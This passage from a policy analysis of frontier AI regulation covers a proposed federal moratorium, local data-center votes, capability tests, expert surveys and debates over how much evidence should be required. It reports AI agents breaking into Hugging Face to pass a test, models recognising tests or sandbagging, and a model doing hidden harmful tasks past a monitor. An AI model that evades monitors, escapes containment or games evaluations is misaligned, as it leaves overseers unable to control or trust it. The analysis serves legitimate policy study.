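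Of the ten warnings in the bill's findings, six are wholly or partly about lost jobs. Only one gives a probability of human extinction, Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of a 10 to 20 percent chance that AI will "wipe us out". Only one is about a data center, Mark Zuckerberg's project in Louisiana. A second list, of calls for regulation or a pause, includes Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei, but both had said they would support slowing down if others did too. The bill partly addresses that condition by banning exports of AI computing hardware to any country without comparable laws. The ban would put pressure on countries that depend on American chips, but it would not stop China from using its own.

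The moratorium also addresses some of the dangers better than others. Halting construction directly prevents new demand for electricity and water. It would slow the growth of computing power, but developers could still train more dangerous models in the data centers they already have. The secretary of energy would have to publish quarterly reports on each data center's water and energy use, emissions, noise, wages and finances, but not on what its models can do. The moratorium would therefore give Congress little new evidence about the risk of extinction when it decided whether to end the pause.

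### Scientific consensus and public support

The findings in S. 4214 also quote the Statement on Superintelligence, published in October 2025 by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk. Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and the other signatories called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it could be built safely and kept under control, and until the public strongly supported building it.

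These conditions correspond closely to risk assessment and risk acceptance. Scientists would judge whether people could control the technology, and the public would judge whether to accept it. Neither group could lift the prohibition alone. In Cambridge, by contrast, a single review board made both judgments, and Congress overrode a risk assessment when it kept saccharin on sale.

The Statement does not specify who would declare that either condition had been met. Suppose 70 percent of AI researchers surveyed think a proposed system would stay under control and 30 percent disagree. One government could call this a broad consensus, while another could say that 30 percent is far too many when the disagreement is about human survival. The answer would also depend on who was surveyed, since many of the people who know the technology best work for companies that would profit from ending the prohibition.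 A statute would need to name a body to make the finding and specify how that body should treat dissent. Public support is easier to define, because a vote in the legislature can serve as the measure.

A consensus might also be impossible to reach, because nobody can directly test whether a superintelligence stays under control without building one. Researchers would have to extrapolate from weaker systems. The 1974 letter on recombinant DNA avoided a similar difficulty by accepting containment as a substitute for knowing the hazard. For AI, this would mean showing that a developer can isolate a system whatever its capabilities. OpenAI's models escaped from isolated test computers in the Hugging Face break-in, which is evidence that developers cannot yet do this reliably even with much weaker systems.

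Many signatories would not consider a permanent prohibition a failure. If they are right that superintelligence could cause human extinction, lifting the prohibition too early would risk a far greater loss than never getting the technology's benefits. Developers would still have a strong reason to fund research on control, as drug companies fund trials, because a convincing result could get the prohibition lifted. But people who expect great benefits from superintelligence can fairly object that a prohibition with no workable way to lift it is a ban, and that its supporters should defend it as one.

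In March 2023, more than 1,000 people signed an earlier open letter, which S. 4214 also quotes, calling for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. The signatories also called on governments to impose a moratorium if companies did not act quickly. The leading companies did not adopt the pause, and no government imposed one.

### The votes on data centers

On November 3, 2026, voters in ten states decided 41 local measures on data centers. They favored new limits or requirements in 40 of them, according to The National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot*. The exception was in Harwood, North Dakota. Across the measures, 77 percent of voters opposed data center development, Mother Jones reported in *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026).

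Voters' stated reasons had little to do with the safety of AI. WVXU's *Here’s how every data center-related ballot measure fared in Ohio* (2026) describes residents who worried about electricity bills, noise, pollution, water and officials' secrecy about projects. In Gallup's *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area*, a national poll from that spring, 71 percent of people opposed a local AI data center, while 53 percent opposed a local nuclear plant. Half of those who opposed data centers cited their use of resources such as water and energy, and fewer cited worries about AI itself.

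The votes are therefore good evidence about which local burdens people will accept, but weak evidence about their views on superintelligence. A voter might welcome superintelligence but oppose a noisy data center next door, or fear superintelligence but want the tax revenue. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) cites an exit poll in which 56 percent of voters called AI and data centers a "crucial or major factor" in their vote for Congress. The poll covered both subjects in one question, so it can't separate concern about AI from concern about data centers either.

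Many of the measures were bans with no end date, often on data centers that draw more than 25 megawatts. Some were moratoria of about 180 days. A Kansas measure imposes a ten-year ban on data centers that use more than 100,000 gallons of water a day, and only another public vote can reverse it, The New Republic reported in *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot All Voted to Ban* (2026).

In Grove City, Ohio, residents moved from a temporary pause to a permanent rule within a few months. The city council passed a one-year moratorium in June, but organizers realized they would have to fight again whenever a pause ended, according to WVXU's *From Trenton to Grove City, data centers are on Ohio ballots* (2026). They proposed a charter amendment requiring a citywide vote on any development that covers at least 50 acres or uses more than a set amount of power or water. It passed with 54.6 percent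 of the vote, while an outright ban on large data centers in nearby Sunbury received 79 percent. The amendment works like a license that voters grant, and it sets no standard of proof for their decision.

Ohio may soon debate statewide how a data center moratorium should end. *Data Centers Are on the Ballot* (Clark, 2026) reports that Governor-elect Amy Acton, a Democrat, campaigned for a pause on new data centers until requirements on energy, the environment and community agreement are in place. Conserve Ohio, the group behind many of the local measures, wants a moratorium of at least 12 months. One of its organizers called Acton's conditional pause "political doublespeak" because it would leave the state open for business, according to WVXU's *2026 vote will impact potential ballot issue to ban big data centers* (2026). Yet Acton's pause could last longer than 12 months if the requirements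 took years to write, or end within weeks if officials wrote weak ones.

The local grounds may also make the measures easier to defend in court. A court applying rational-basis review would probably not require a clear technical basis for the 25-megawatt limit, which critics doubt it has. If Congress reserved the regulation of catastrophic AI risk to the federal government, a city could still defend a limit based on electricity or land use, much as California defended its halt to nuclear plants.

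These measures will do little to slow frontier AI on their own. In Ohio, projects that already have permits or are under construction will largely go ahead, and a company that one town turns away can look for land in another. A state can close off more sites at once. In July 2026, New York became the first state to pause very large data centers, by executive order, according to S&P Global. Maine's legislature passed a statewide moratorium earlier that year, but the governor vetoed it, MultiState reported. But a state can only block data centers within its own borders, and its residents can still use models trained elsewhere.

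## What can the present evidence about frontier AI establish?

Residents who oppose a data center can measure its noise and check their electricity bills. Evidence about the catastrophic risks of the AI models it runs is harder to get. Most of it comes from tests of what models can do, experiments with people who use them, developers' own reports and expert opinion.

### Tests of hacking ability

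The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, has published some of the clearest results on cyberattacks. In 2026 it tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview on exercises in which the model had to break into a system and retrieve a hidden "flag". The model succeeded 73 percent of the time on expert-level exercises, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. Before April 2025, no model could complete an exercise that hard.

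These exercises test one skill at a time, so AISI also built a simulated company network in which a full takeover requires 32 steps and would take a person an estimated 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, in 3 of 10 attempts, but it failed to complete a second simulation built around industrial equipment. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version of the model later completed the first simulation in 6 of 10 attempts and the second in 3 of 10.

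Ten attempts are too few to measure a success rate precisely, since three successes are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 7 to 65 percent. Capability evaluations are also better at showing danger than safety. A single success is enough to show that a model can carry out the attack, but a failure proves much less, because a newer version may succeed, as happened with the second simulation, or the same version may succeed with more computing power.

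The simulations were also easier than many real attacks. AISI told the model to attack and gave it access to the network. No defenders were watching, and setting off alarms carried no penalty. AISI concludes that Mythos Preview can attack at least small, weakly defended company networks, but AISI cannot say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones.

This is ample evidence for a legislature. An agency that had to find a significant risk would need to know more, including how many real networks are as weak as the simulated one and how many attackers could get access to such a model. The Hugging Face break-in provides a small part of that evidence, because the target was a real company.

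### Trends and the end of the ruler

A regulator also wants to know how fast these abilities are growing. METR, the nonprofit evaluator, measures this with a "time horizon". It times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, then estimates the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. A model's chance of success can still vary widely among tasks of similar length. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, and among tasks of roughly that length it always solved about a third and always failed another third.

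AISI uses a similar measure for hacking, with a success rate of 80 percent. In November 2025 it estimated that the horizon was doubling every 8 months, and in February 2026 it revised this to 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends. AISI does not offer either trend as a prediction, but the difference between them matters for slow institutions. EPA took about three years to finish its lead rule. In that time, the horizon would grow about 23-fold if it doubled every 8 months and about 200-fold if it doubled every 4.7 months.

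The best models also exceed what current tests can reliably measure. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* has carried a notice since May 2026, added the same day METR put Mythos Preview on its chart, that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with METR's current tasks. METR (2026) had expanded its collection to 228 tasks in January, but only 31 of them take a person eight hours or more. AISI has only six hacking tasks that long, and Mythos Preview solved all six every time. When a model solves nearly all the longest tasks, testers cannot tell how far beyond them its limit lies.

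Even shorter horizons are uncertain. In March METR (2026) estimated that correcting errors in the human completion times might lower the leading models' horizons by about 30 percent, though it could not rule out any reduction from zero to 60 percent. Horizons also vary with the kind of work. METR (2026) found that they were 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that require a model to look at a screen and operate a computer. A long horizon in programming is therefore weak evidence of how well a model would do laboratory work.

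These measurements can help officials choose which models to examine and how often to revise a rule. They would make a poor legal limit, because a statute that required a license for any model with a 100-hour horizon would depend on a number that nobody can currently measure. Congress could instead require closer examination of any model that solves nearly all the longest tasks in an official collection, since testers can establish whether a model has done so.

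### A trial with beginners in a laboratory

A model that answers a virologist's questions well may still not help someone with little laboratory experience very much. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 153 such people, most of them undergraduates. They worked in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, for eight weeks in the summer of 2025. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the leading AI models, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests, and the other 76 to use the internet with AI tools blocked.

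Participants worked without human guidance on five tasks that together resembled producing a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus does not cause disease. The main measure was how many people completed the three central tasks. Four people with AI did so (5.2 percent), and five without it (6.6 percent).

The trial does not show that the models gave no help, because so few people finished that chance could easily hide a large effect. The 95 percent confidence interval for the ratio of the success rate with AI to the rate without it runs from 0.24 to 2.62. The data are therefore compatible with AI cutting a beginner's chance of success from 6.6 percent to about a quarter of that, or raising it to about 17 percent. The researchers calculated that if AI had truly doubled the odds of success, a trial like theirs would have had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting it.

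Other results suggest the models gave modest help. With AI, 69 percent of participants succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55 percent without it. For 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked, the share of participants who got that far was also higher with AI. When the researchers combined all five tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this combined analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the result they planned to report.

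In a trial meant to show safety, researchers would decide in advance how large an increase in success from using the AI is tolerable, say 1.5-fold, and the trial would pass only if the whole confidence interval lay below that limit. If the success rate were 6.6 percent and the AI made no difference, a standard approximation gives about 2,700 participants for an 80 percent chance of passing, nearly 18 times as many as Hong and colleagues had.

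An agency with the burden of proof could not show a significant risk from this trial alone, because the interval includes zero effect. The interval also includes a large effect, so a developer with the burden of proof could not use the trial to obtain a license.

The trial may overstate or understate what a real attacker could do with AI. The researchers supplied equipment and materials that an attacker would have to obtain, and they simplified some of the work. But the participants had only four hours of training in using AI, and people who know the tools better might get more from them. The newest models in the trial, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, became available only in its last weeks, and developers have since released several newer generations. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their results as an estimate of the worst case. A regulator could shorten the delay between a model's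 release and its testing by keeping a laboratory and a pool of volunteers ready to repeat the same tasks with each new generation.

### Compared with what?

The trial measures marginal risk because the group without AI shows what people could already do with a search engine. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) quotes the venture capitalist Martin Casado, who argues that governments should create new rules only once they understand the marginal risks of AI. The comparison is sensible up to a point, since a model that only repeats a library book adds no danger and banning it would protect nobody.

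However, the result depends on the starting point. Suppose 6 percent of beginners would succeed at a dangerous task using the internet alone, and each of ten successive models raises that rate by one percentage point. Each increase seems too small to justify restricting a model when compared with the model before it, but together they raise the success rate to 16 percent. In *Ethyl*, the court let EPA avoid this problem by counting lead from all sources.

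Using a world without AI as the baseline has the opposite problem. It shows how much danger the technology has added, but overstates what a government would achieve by blocking one model when nine similar ones remain available. A legislature considering a rule for all frontier models should therefore compare them with the internet alone, while an official considering an order against one model should also ask what people would use instead.

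The risk a model adds also depends on how likely an epidemic is without AI. The agency described earlier would act if a model added at least 1 in 10,000 to the yearly chance of an epidemic that kills 100,000 people. If beginners had a 1 in 5,000 chance per year of causing one without AI, a 1.4-fold increase would add 0.8 in 10,000, just below the limit, while a 2.6-fold increase would add 3.2 in 10,000, above it. If the chance without AI were 1 in 50,000, even the larger increase would stay well below the limit. Nobody has measured this starting chance, because no beginner is known to have caused such an epidemic.

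### What Anthropic found about its own model

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026, it judged the model against two levels of chemical and biological danger. A model at the lower level, CB-1, could significantly help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. The higher level, CB-2, concerns new weapons, which take rare expertise to develop. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) treats Opus 5.5 as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2.

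The first conclusion is a precaution. Anthropic (2026) wrote of a closely related model that it is difficult to say with full confidence whether any model passes the lower level. The company therefore assumes that its leading models do, and runs filters that block requests for that kind of help. The second conclusion rests largely on experts who probed the model for weaknesses. They found that Opus 5.5 struggled to produce original ideas, sometimes misrepresented research because it relied on papers' abstracts, and made scientific errors that users without expertise did not notice.

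These conclusions deserve different amounts of trust. Anthropic has some reason not to exaggerate a model's danger, because treating a model as dangerous costs money and the filters annoy customers by blocking harmless questions, although a reputation for powerful models can also attract investors. Finding that a model has not reached CB-2 spares the company further precautions, so outsiders most need to check that conclusion.

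Anthropic cites outside testing by METR for its findings on AI research, but its summary cites no independent confirmation of its chemical and biological findings. Its launch announcement, *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026), also names a second outside tester, Frontier Design, but does not connect it to those findings. METR's testing was limited to five tasks and 10 business days of access to the model (METR, 2026). METR drafted the summary of its work, and Anthropic could edit the draft before METR approved the final text. METR states that it did not set out to verify whether the model complied with any particular threshold in Anthropic's policies.

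Anthropic could still be right despite the lack of confirmation. The weaknesses it describes are specific enough for independent scientists to look for them. A licensing agency could treat developers' findings as the FDA treats drug companies' trials, if it had access to the underlying records and could repeat the most important tests.

An agency that had to prove a significant risk might instead want to cite the CB-1 label against the company. That would be unwise if the label is only a precaution, because developers would learn to be less cautious. American courts generally do not let an injured person prove negligence by showing that the defendant made repairs after the accident, because allowing that evidence might discourage repairs. Congress could likewise let developers adopt a cautious label without admitting that the danger is real, while giving the agency the test results behind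 the label.

Outsiders can already check some safeguards. SecureBio, a biosecurity group, regularly sends models a set of 542 biology prompts and records which ones they refuse. Its *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) covers models from ten developers between October 6 and November 5. Most results barely changed, but one Anthropic model went from answering about 37 percent of the harmless prompts to answering about 57 percent. That may well be an improvement, but it shows that a model's behavior can change without a new release. A license based on launch-day tests should therefore require new tests when the safeguards change.

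### Models that recognize a test

Developers also test how models behave, such as whether they stay within the limits that users set. A model may recognize such a test because the scenario looks artificial or resembles tests described in its training data. It may then behave better than it would in ordinary use, as Volkswagen's cars did in emissions tests. A model could also perform below its ability if it had learned that a high score leads to restrictions.

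Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that a model would sabotage its users' work, and that a test catches 90 percent of models that would. If the model passes, the chance falls to about 1 percent. Now suppose that models that would sabotage work recognize the test 80 percent of the time and behave well whenever they do. The test then catches only 18 percent of them, and a pass lowers the chance to about 8 percent.

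Bad behavior in a test is harder to dismiss than good behavior, though a model might act differently if it thinks the victims are imaginary. Models can also behave badly when they know they are being tested. The agents that broke into Hugging Face, a real company, did so to pass what they knew was a test.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation of its analysis that "evaluation awareness may be more prevalent than we believe". One safeguard is to read the reasoning that a model writes out before it acts. Anthropic tested whether Opus 5.5 could carry out a hidden harmful task without an automated monitor noticing. The monitor almost always caught the model when it could read this reasoning, but when it could not, Opus 5.5 succeeded 49 percent of the time on one test. The monitor's success therefore depends on the model continuing to write down what it is doing. Regulators would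 also want evidence from real use, such as incident reports, because that evidence does not depend on the model believing that a test is real.

### Asking the experts

Researchers cannot run trials of deliberate epidemics or human extinction, so they ask experts to estimate the probabilities. In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (2025), the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 46 specialists in biology and biosecurity and 22 skilled forecasters. The specialists' median estimate of the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths was 0.3 percent. The estimate rose to 1.5 percent when they assumed that AI could match a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting. It fell to about 0.4 percent when they also assumed safeguards on models and screening of orders for synthetic DNA.

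At face value, the increase of 1.2 percentage points is 120 times the limit of 1 in 10,000 in the agency example. But experts have made large errors in both directions about the steps leading to such an epidemic. Most of those in the survey expected AI to reach the virologists' level only after 2030, but a written test suggested that a model had already done so in the spring of 2025. Before the biology trial, another group of specialists and forecasters predicted that 27 percent of the beginners with AI, or about 21 of the 77, would complete the central laboratory tasks, but only four did.

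Estimates of extinction risk are even harder to check. In late 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers. They asked some how likely future AI is to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, and the median answer was 5 percent. They asked others how likely people's inability to control advanced AI is to cause the same outcome, and the median answer was 10 percent. The second event is one way for the first to happen, so it cannot be more likely. The answers evidently depend on the wording as well as on what the researchers know.

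Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, object to such numbers altogether. "We have no past data to calibrate our predictions," they write, in a passage that Casper and colleagues quote. The FAA could use records of flights and failures to estimate how many more 737 MAX aircraft would crash. Estimating the chance that AI ends human civilization would require a reference class, a set of similar past cases, but no civilization has built a superintelligence before.

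This is a good reason not to treat a survey's median as a measured rate in a cost-benefit calculation. It does not show that the risk is small, because someone who says the chance is negligible has no reference class either. The objection is weaker for the epidemic survey, since researchers can measure some of the steps, such as how often beginners succeed in a laboratory, and compare the forecasts with the results.

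Legislatures can rely on expert surveys more freely than agencies can. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025), in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, note that experts disagree about how likely severe harms from AI are, and they advise legislators to use simulations and historical comparisons as well as observed harm. *Carhart* lets a legislature act when experts disagree. An agency that relied on a survey alone would risk losing even under *Ethyl*, which does not permit guesswork. It would do better to ask experts about a missing step in its argument and support the rest with data.

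### Matching evidence to decisions

The case for government action is strongest for hacking. AISI's independent tests have shown that models can do it, and real companies have suffered break-ins, so an agency would mainly need to estimate how much damage attackers could do to defended systems. For biological weapons, developers already treat their models as dangerous, but the results of the best experiment are consistent with both a harmful effect and no effect. For loss of control, the evidence is mostly smaller incidents, behavioral tests that a model may recognize as tests, and expert opinion.

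Legislators could cite any of this evidence for a ban on ordinary products, although rational-basis review does not require them to have any. Author's analysis of how far each kind of evidence would go on its own:

| Evidence | Rational basis for a ban | Finding of significant risk | License | Emergency order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability evaluations, such as AISI's cyber tests | More than enough | Strong on ability, but the agency also needs evidence about real targets and attackers | A dangerous result can justify refusal or conditions; a good result does not prove safety | Useful if a new result reveals a severe ability that safeguards do not contain |
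| Controlled trials, such as the biology trial | Enough, because a harmful effect remains plausible | Not enough, because the interval includes no effect | Not enough for the developer, because the interval includes a large effect | Usually too slow |
| Developers' own findings, such as those on Opus 5.5 | Enough | Helpful when based on test results, less so when only a precaution | A normal starting point, if the agency can check the records | Often the earliest warning, if the developer shares it in time |
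| Expert judgment, such as surveys of catastrophic risk | Enough | Can fill a gap in other evidence, but is weak alone | Cannot replace tests of the model | Weak, unless the experts have examined a specific and immediate danger |

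## How much evidence should be enough?

People disagree about how much evidence the law should require about the risks of frontier AI. The dispute became prominent in 2024, when California's legislature passed SB 1047. Representative Zoe Lofgren and other members of Congress urged Governor Newsom to reject the bill, partly because they saw "little scientific evidence" that advanced models cause mass casualties.

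### Why Newsom vetoed SB 1047

Newsom objected mainly to which models the bill covered. It applied to large, expensive models, but he argued in the Office of the Governor of California's *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024) that smaller, specialized ones might be just as dangerous or more so. The public could therefore get a "false sense of security", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024). He also objected that the bill would impose strict standards on even a large system's most basic functions, even if no one used it in a high-risk setting. Google, Meta and OpenAI had opposed the bill, while Anthropic and Elon Musk cautiously supported it, according to Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024).

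Neither objection depends on a lack of evidence. Newsom wanted an approach based on "empirical evidence and science", but he also wrote that California "cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe". According to the governor's office, he favored safety protocols and proactive guardrails.

His point about small models supports adding them to the bill more than it supports leaving the large ones out. His point about settings makes sense for a biased hiring tool, which causes harm only where employers use it. It makes less sense for weapons, because a model that can help build a weapon is dangerous even if its developer sells it for writing emails.

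### The case for strong evidence first

*A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* (Bommasani, Arora et al., 2024), published five days before the veto, argued that "highly committal policy" should meet a high evidentiary standard. It warned that major legislation could do more harm than good if legislators did not clearly understand the risks. It called for researchers to measure marginal risk, and found no solid evidence behind the computing thresholds in President Biden's executive order and the EU's AI Act. After the veto, Newsom asked one co-author, the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, for advice.

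They did not define "highly committal" or say how high the standard should be. A permanent ban would surely count, but a registry of capable models probably would not, since they thought one might improve transparency. They also wanted an early-warning system as soon as possible because they expected much riskier models soon.

Venture capitalist Martin Casado wants governments to understand AI's marginal risks before making new rules, but he defines those risks more narrowly than the group does. In *Base AI Policy on Evidence, Not Existential Angst*, Casado (2024) counts only a new class of risk that requires a fundamental change in policy. He argues for waiting partly because earlier alarms proved false. People called OpenAI's GPT-2 too dangerous to release, yet far more powerful models have since been in use for years with little effect on security threats. Others predicted that deepfakes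 would distort the 2024 presidential election, but he saw no meaningful example.

Casado told Fortune (2024) that as an investor he clearly had a bias, and that academics and technologists should lead the discussion instead. His firm, Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), argues in *To Regulate AI Effectively, Focus on How It's Used* that agencies should enforce existing law first, and that any new federal law should define the marginal risk it addresses.

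The false alarms are a good reason to distrust confident predictions of harm, but they provide little evidence about models with abilities that GPT-2 lacked. Casado's description of marginal risk as mostly "research questions and hypotheticals" is also out of date for hacking, because OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Transformer notes that many calls for evidence imply that policymakers should leave catastrophic risks alone until they learn more. That is a fair reading of Casado, but less fair to Bommasani and Arora's group, which wanted to start looking for those risks at once.

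### How a high bar can hide a risk

Casper and colleagues reply that the available evidence is biased, so a government that waits for it will neglect some risks more than others. Companies choose what to disclose. After Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some users in February 2023, Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report explaining it. Researchers also study what they can easily measure. For example, they can count a model's openly prejudiced statements more easily than they can detect its subtler associations.

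Unprecedented disasters leave no evidence until they happen. The space shuttle Challenger flew nine successful missions before it exploded in 1986, and engineers dismissed warnings partly because of those successes. But nine successes were weak evidence of safety, because they are compatible with a failure rate as high as 28 percent at the 95 percent confidence level.

These are serious problems, but other biases make risks look larger than they are. A researcher who finds an alarming ability in a model, for example, may get more attention than one who finds nothing. A government therefore can't correct for bias just by assuming every risk is larger than it looks.

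The tobacco and fossil fuel industries show how companies can exploit a demand for proof. In 1965 a cancer doctor told Congress to take no action on smoking without "reasonably positive evidence", and Casper and colleagues compare his words with similar ones in the 2024 letter to Newsom. But a great deal of evidence existed by 1965. A 1954 study had found a 52 percent higher death rate among smokers, and the Surgeon General had formally linked smoking to lung cancer in 1964. The evidence that AI helps beginners make biological weapons is much weaker, so asking for more is not necessarily a delaying tactic. It becomes one when people keep raising their demands as evidence arrives, or when the companies demanding evidence are withholding it.

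Casper and colleagues also criticize Bommasani and Arora's group for not disclosing that five members had ties to companies that AI rules might affect, including Meta. In October 2024, the group added a note that acknowledged unlisted affiliations but didn't name them. Such ties are a reason to check an argument carefully, but they don't refute it.

### Rules that produce evidence

Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do with their systems, from process regulation, which governs how they do it. They accept that limited scientific understanding can be a legitimate reason to postpone substantive rules, but they think it is a reason to adopt process rules, because these produce the missing information.

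Casper and colleagues propose 15 goals of this kind. A government would set up an institute to study AI risks, and developers would register frontier systems, assess their risks, hire independent assessors and report incidents. Developers would also document their security, computing use and shutdown procedures, and the law would protect whistleblowers. By their count, the EU had fully adopted nine of the 15 by February 2025 and the United States only one, the government institute. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act have since added some of the others at state level.

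Companies have a reason not to produce this evidence voluntarily. Lawyers advise them against writing down dangers, because an engineer's email about a design flaw can later persuade a jury that the company knew about it. If every developer must keep such records, careful developers are no longer at a disadvantage for keeping them.

One objection to process rules is that they can lead to substantive ones. Casper and colleagues answer that this would happen only if the new information persuaded policymakers, which is what evidence-based policy is supposed to allow. This answer works for most of their goals, but they would also let courts compare a defendant's safety records with those of other developers. A developer that expected this would feel pressure to match its rivals' precautions, so the rule could in practice limit what it releases.

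The two groups of researchers agree more than their papers' titles suggest. One wants strong evidence for policies that involve a major commitment, and the other accepts that weak evidence can justify postponing substantive rules. Casado disagrees with both if he would also postpone reporting duties until governments understand the marginal risk. Developers hold much of the information governments would need to understand that risk.

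### The California Report

After the veto, Newsom asked Li and two colleagues to prepare the California Report, published in June 2025. Rishi Bommasani was a lead writer of both this report and the 2024 proposal. In the new report, Bommasani and colleagues take no position on any bill and still recommend that policymakers focus on marginal risk. But they also defend relying on predictions as well as observed harm, pointing out that nobody needs to see a nuclear weapon explode to know that it would do extensive damage.

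This comparison is persuasive when scientists understand the mechanism, as physicists do when they calculate the energy of a nuclear explosion. Nobody can calculate whether an advanced model would escape control, and a simulation of such an escape depends much more on its designers' assumptions.

The report's historical cases mainly support disclosure. In 1968 a study for the American Petroleum Institute linked carbon dioxide to melting ice caps and rising seas. ExxonMobil's researchers later projected global warming fairly accurately while the company publicly stressed the uncertainty. Bommasani and colleagues do not claim that AI companies have the same motives, but they conclude that governments should require companies to share what they know and let outsiders check it. They also recommend protecting whistleblowers and collecting reports of harm. SB 53, which Newsom signed three months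 later, includes several of these measures, though not the outside checks.

The report also describes how the evidence grew after the veto. OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94 percent of expert virologists on a test, and Anthropic added safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model needed them. People who wanted to wait for more evidence in September 2024 got some within nine months, but not enough to settle the dispute.

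### A rule for deciding

Decision theory offers a way to see what the disagreement is about. Let *p* be the probability of a catastrophe, *L* the loss it would cause, *r* the share of that probability that a restriction would remove, and *C* the restriction's cost, including the benefits people would miss. The restriction is worth imposing if

*p* × *r* × *L* > *C*.

Dividing by *r* × *L* gives the threshold: *p* must exceed *C* / (*r* × *L*).

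Suppose a catastrophe would cost $10 trillion, and a restriction costing $100 billion would halve its probability. (All figures in this and the following examples are invented.) The restriction is worth its cost if the probability of catastrophe without it is above a threshold of 2 percent, which is $100 billion divided by $5 trillion. If the probability is 5 percent, as a worried adviser might estimate, the restriction prevents an expected loss of $250 billion and is worth its cost. If the probability is 0.1 percent, as a skeptical adviser might estimate, the restriction prevents an expected loss of only $5 billion, which is $95 billion less than it costs.

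An official who trusts both advisers equally could average their estimates and get 2.55 percent, just enough to justify the restriction. If the official gives the skeptic's estimate 70 percent of the weight, the average falls to 1.57 percent and the restriction is no longer justified.

An official who refuses to estimate the probability *p* must still decide whether to impose the restriction. If they accept the other figures, rejecting it means acting as if *p* were below 2 percent, and imposing it means acting as if *p* were higher.

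The other figures are also open to dispute. If foreign developers carried on and the restriction therefore removed only a tenth of the risk, the threshold would rise to 10 percent. If the loss were $1,000 trillion, because the catastrophe might end civilization, the threshold would fall to 0.02 percent and even the skeptic's estimate would justify the restriction. But people could defend almost any restriction this way by imagining a large enough loss. Requiring evidence of a plausible way for the harm to happen, as European courts do when they reject "mere conjecture", rules out some of these arguments without requiring a precise probability.

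Bommasani and colleagues cite Britain's Stern Review as a successful use of similar arithmetic. It estimated that unchecked climate change could cost 5 to 20 percent of global output a year, while reducing emissions would cost about 1 percent. The review's economists could draw on measured temperatures and well-tested physics, but nobody has an equally solid basis for estimating the probability that AI causes a catastrophe.

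### When is it worth waiting?

The simple rule treats the choice as one officials make only once. If they can learn more and change their minds, waiting may be valuable. Suppose the $100 billion restriction costs $10 billion a year for ten years, the risk is spread evenly over those years, and a one-year study will show which of the two advisers is right. Suppose also that the official thinks each adviser is equally likely to be right.

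A restriction that stays in force for ten years whatever the study finds has an expected net benefit of about $28 billion. If officials wait for the study and restrict AI only if the worried adviser is right, the expected net benefit rises to about $68 billion. Imposing the restriction now and lifting it if the skeptic is right raises it slightly more, to about $70 billion. Most of the gain comes from being able to act on the study's findings, so a government that cannot lift its restrictions loses much more than one that starts a year late.

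The result changes if half the risk falls in the first year, perhaps because a developer is about to publish a model's weights, which nobody can then recall. In that case, waiting is worth only about $18 billion, the temporary restriction is worth about $71 billion, and even the ten-year commitment is better than waiting.

Waiting also has little value for questions that Weinberg would have called trans-scientific. People who want to wait for evidence should be able to say which study they are waiting for and what result would change their minds.

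Both action and inaction can be hard to reverse. Bommasani and colleagues use the internet to illustrate inaction. Researchers were warning of poor computer security in the 1970s, and in 1988 a student's program disabled 5 to 10 percent of connected machines within a day. Yet the insecure design lasted because later systems depended on it. The example shows that early choices can last, but it doesn't show that caution is always better, since stricter security at the start might have slowed a very useful technology. A ban can also be hard to reverse, because researchers find other work and the ban's supporters defend it.

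### Precaution against catastrophe

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein is a well-known critic of strong precaution. In *Laws of Fear* (2005) he argued that the precautionary principle threatens to be "paralyzing", because it forbids regulation, inaction "and every step in between". Each option carries some risk. A pause in AI development might prevent a disaster, but it might also delay a vaccine or leave a country worse defended against hackers.

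Sunstein nevertheless made an exception for catastrophes. Druzin and colleagues describe his "Anti-Catastrophe Principle" for potentially catastrophic risks to which people cannot assign a probability. Under it, regulators should allow a large margin of safety and demand less evidence that the harm is probable, but choose the least costly way of achieving their goal. Druzin and colleagues conclude that this principle would justify regulating AI's existential risk without conclusive evidence.

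Evidence that regulation is cost-effective would justify some regulation, but it would not settle how much. Cost-effectiveness analysis can identify the cheapest way to reach a given level of safety, but not which level is worth paying for. A reporting duty and a worldwide ban could each be a cost-effective way to reach a different level of safety.

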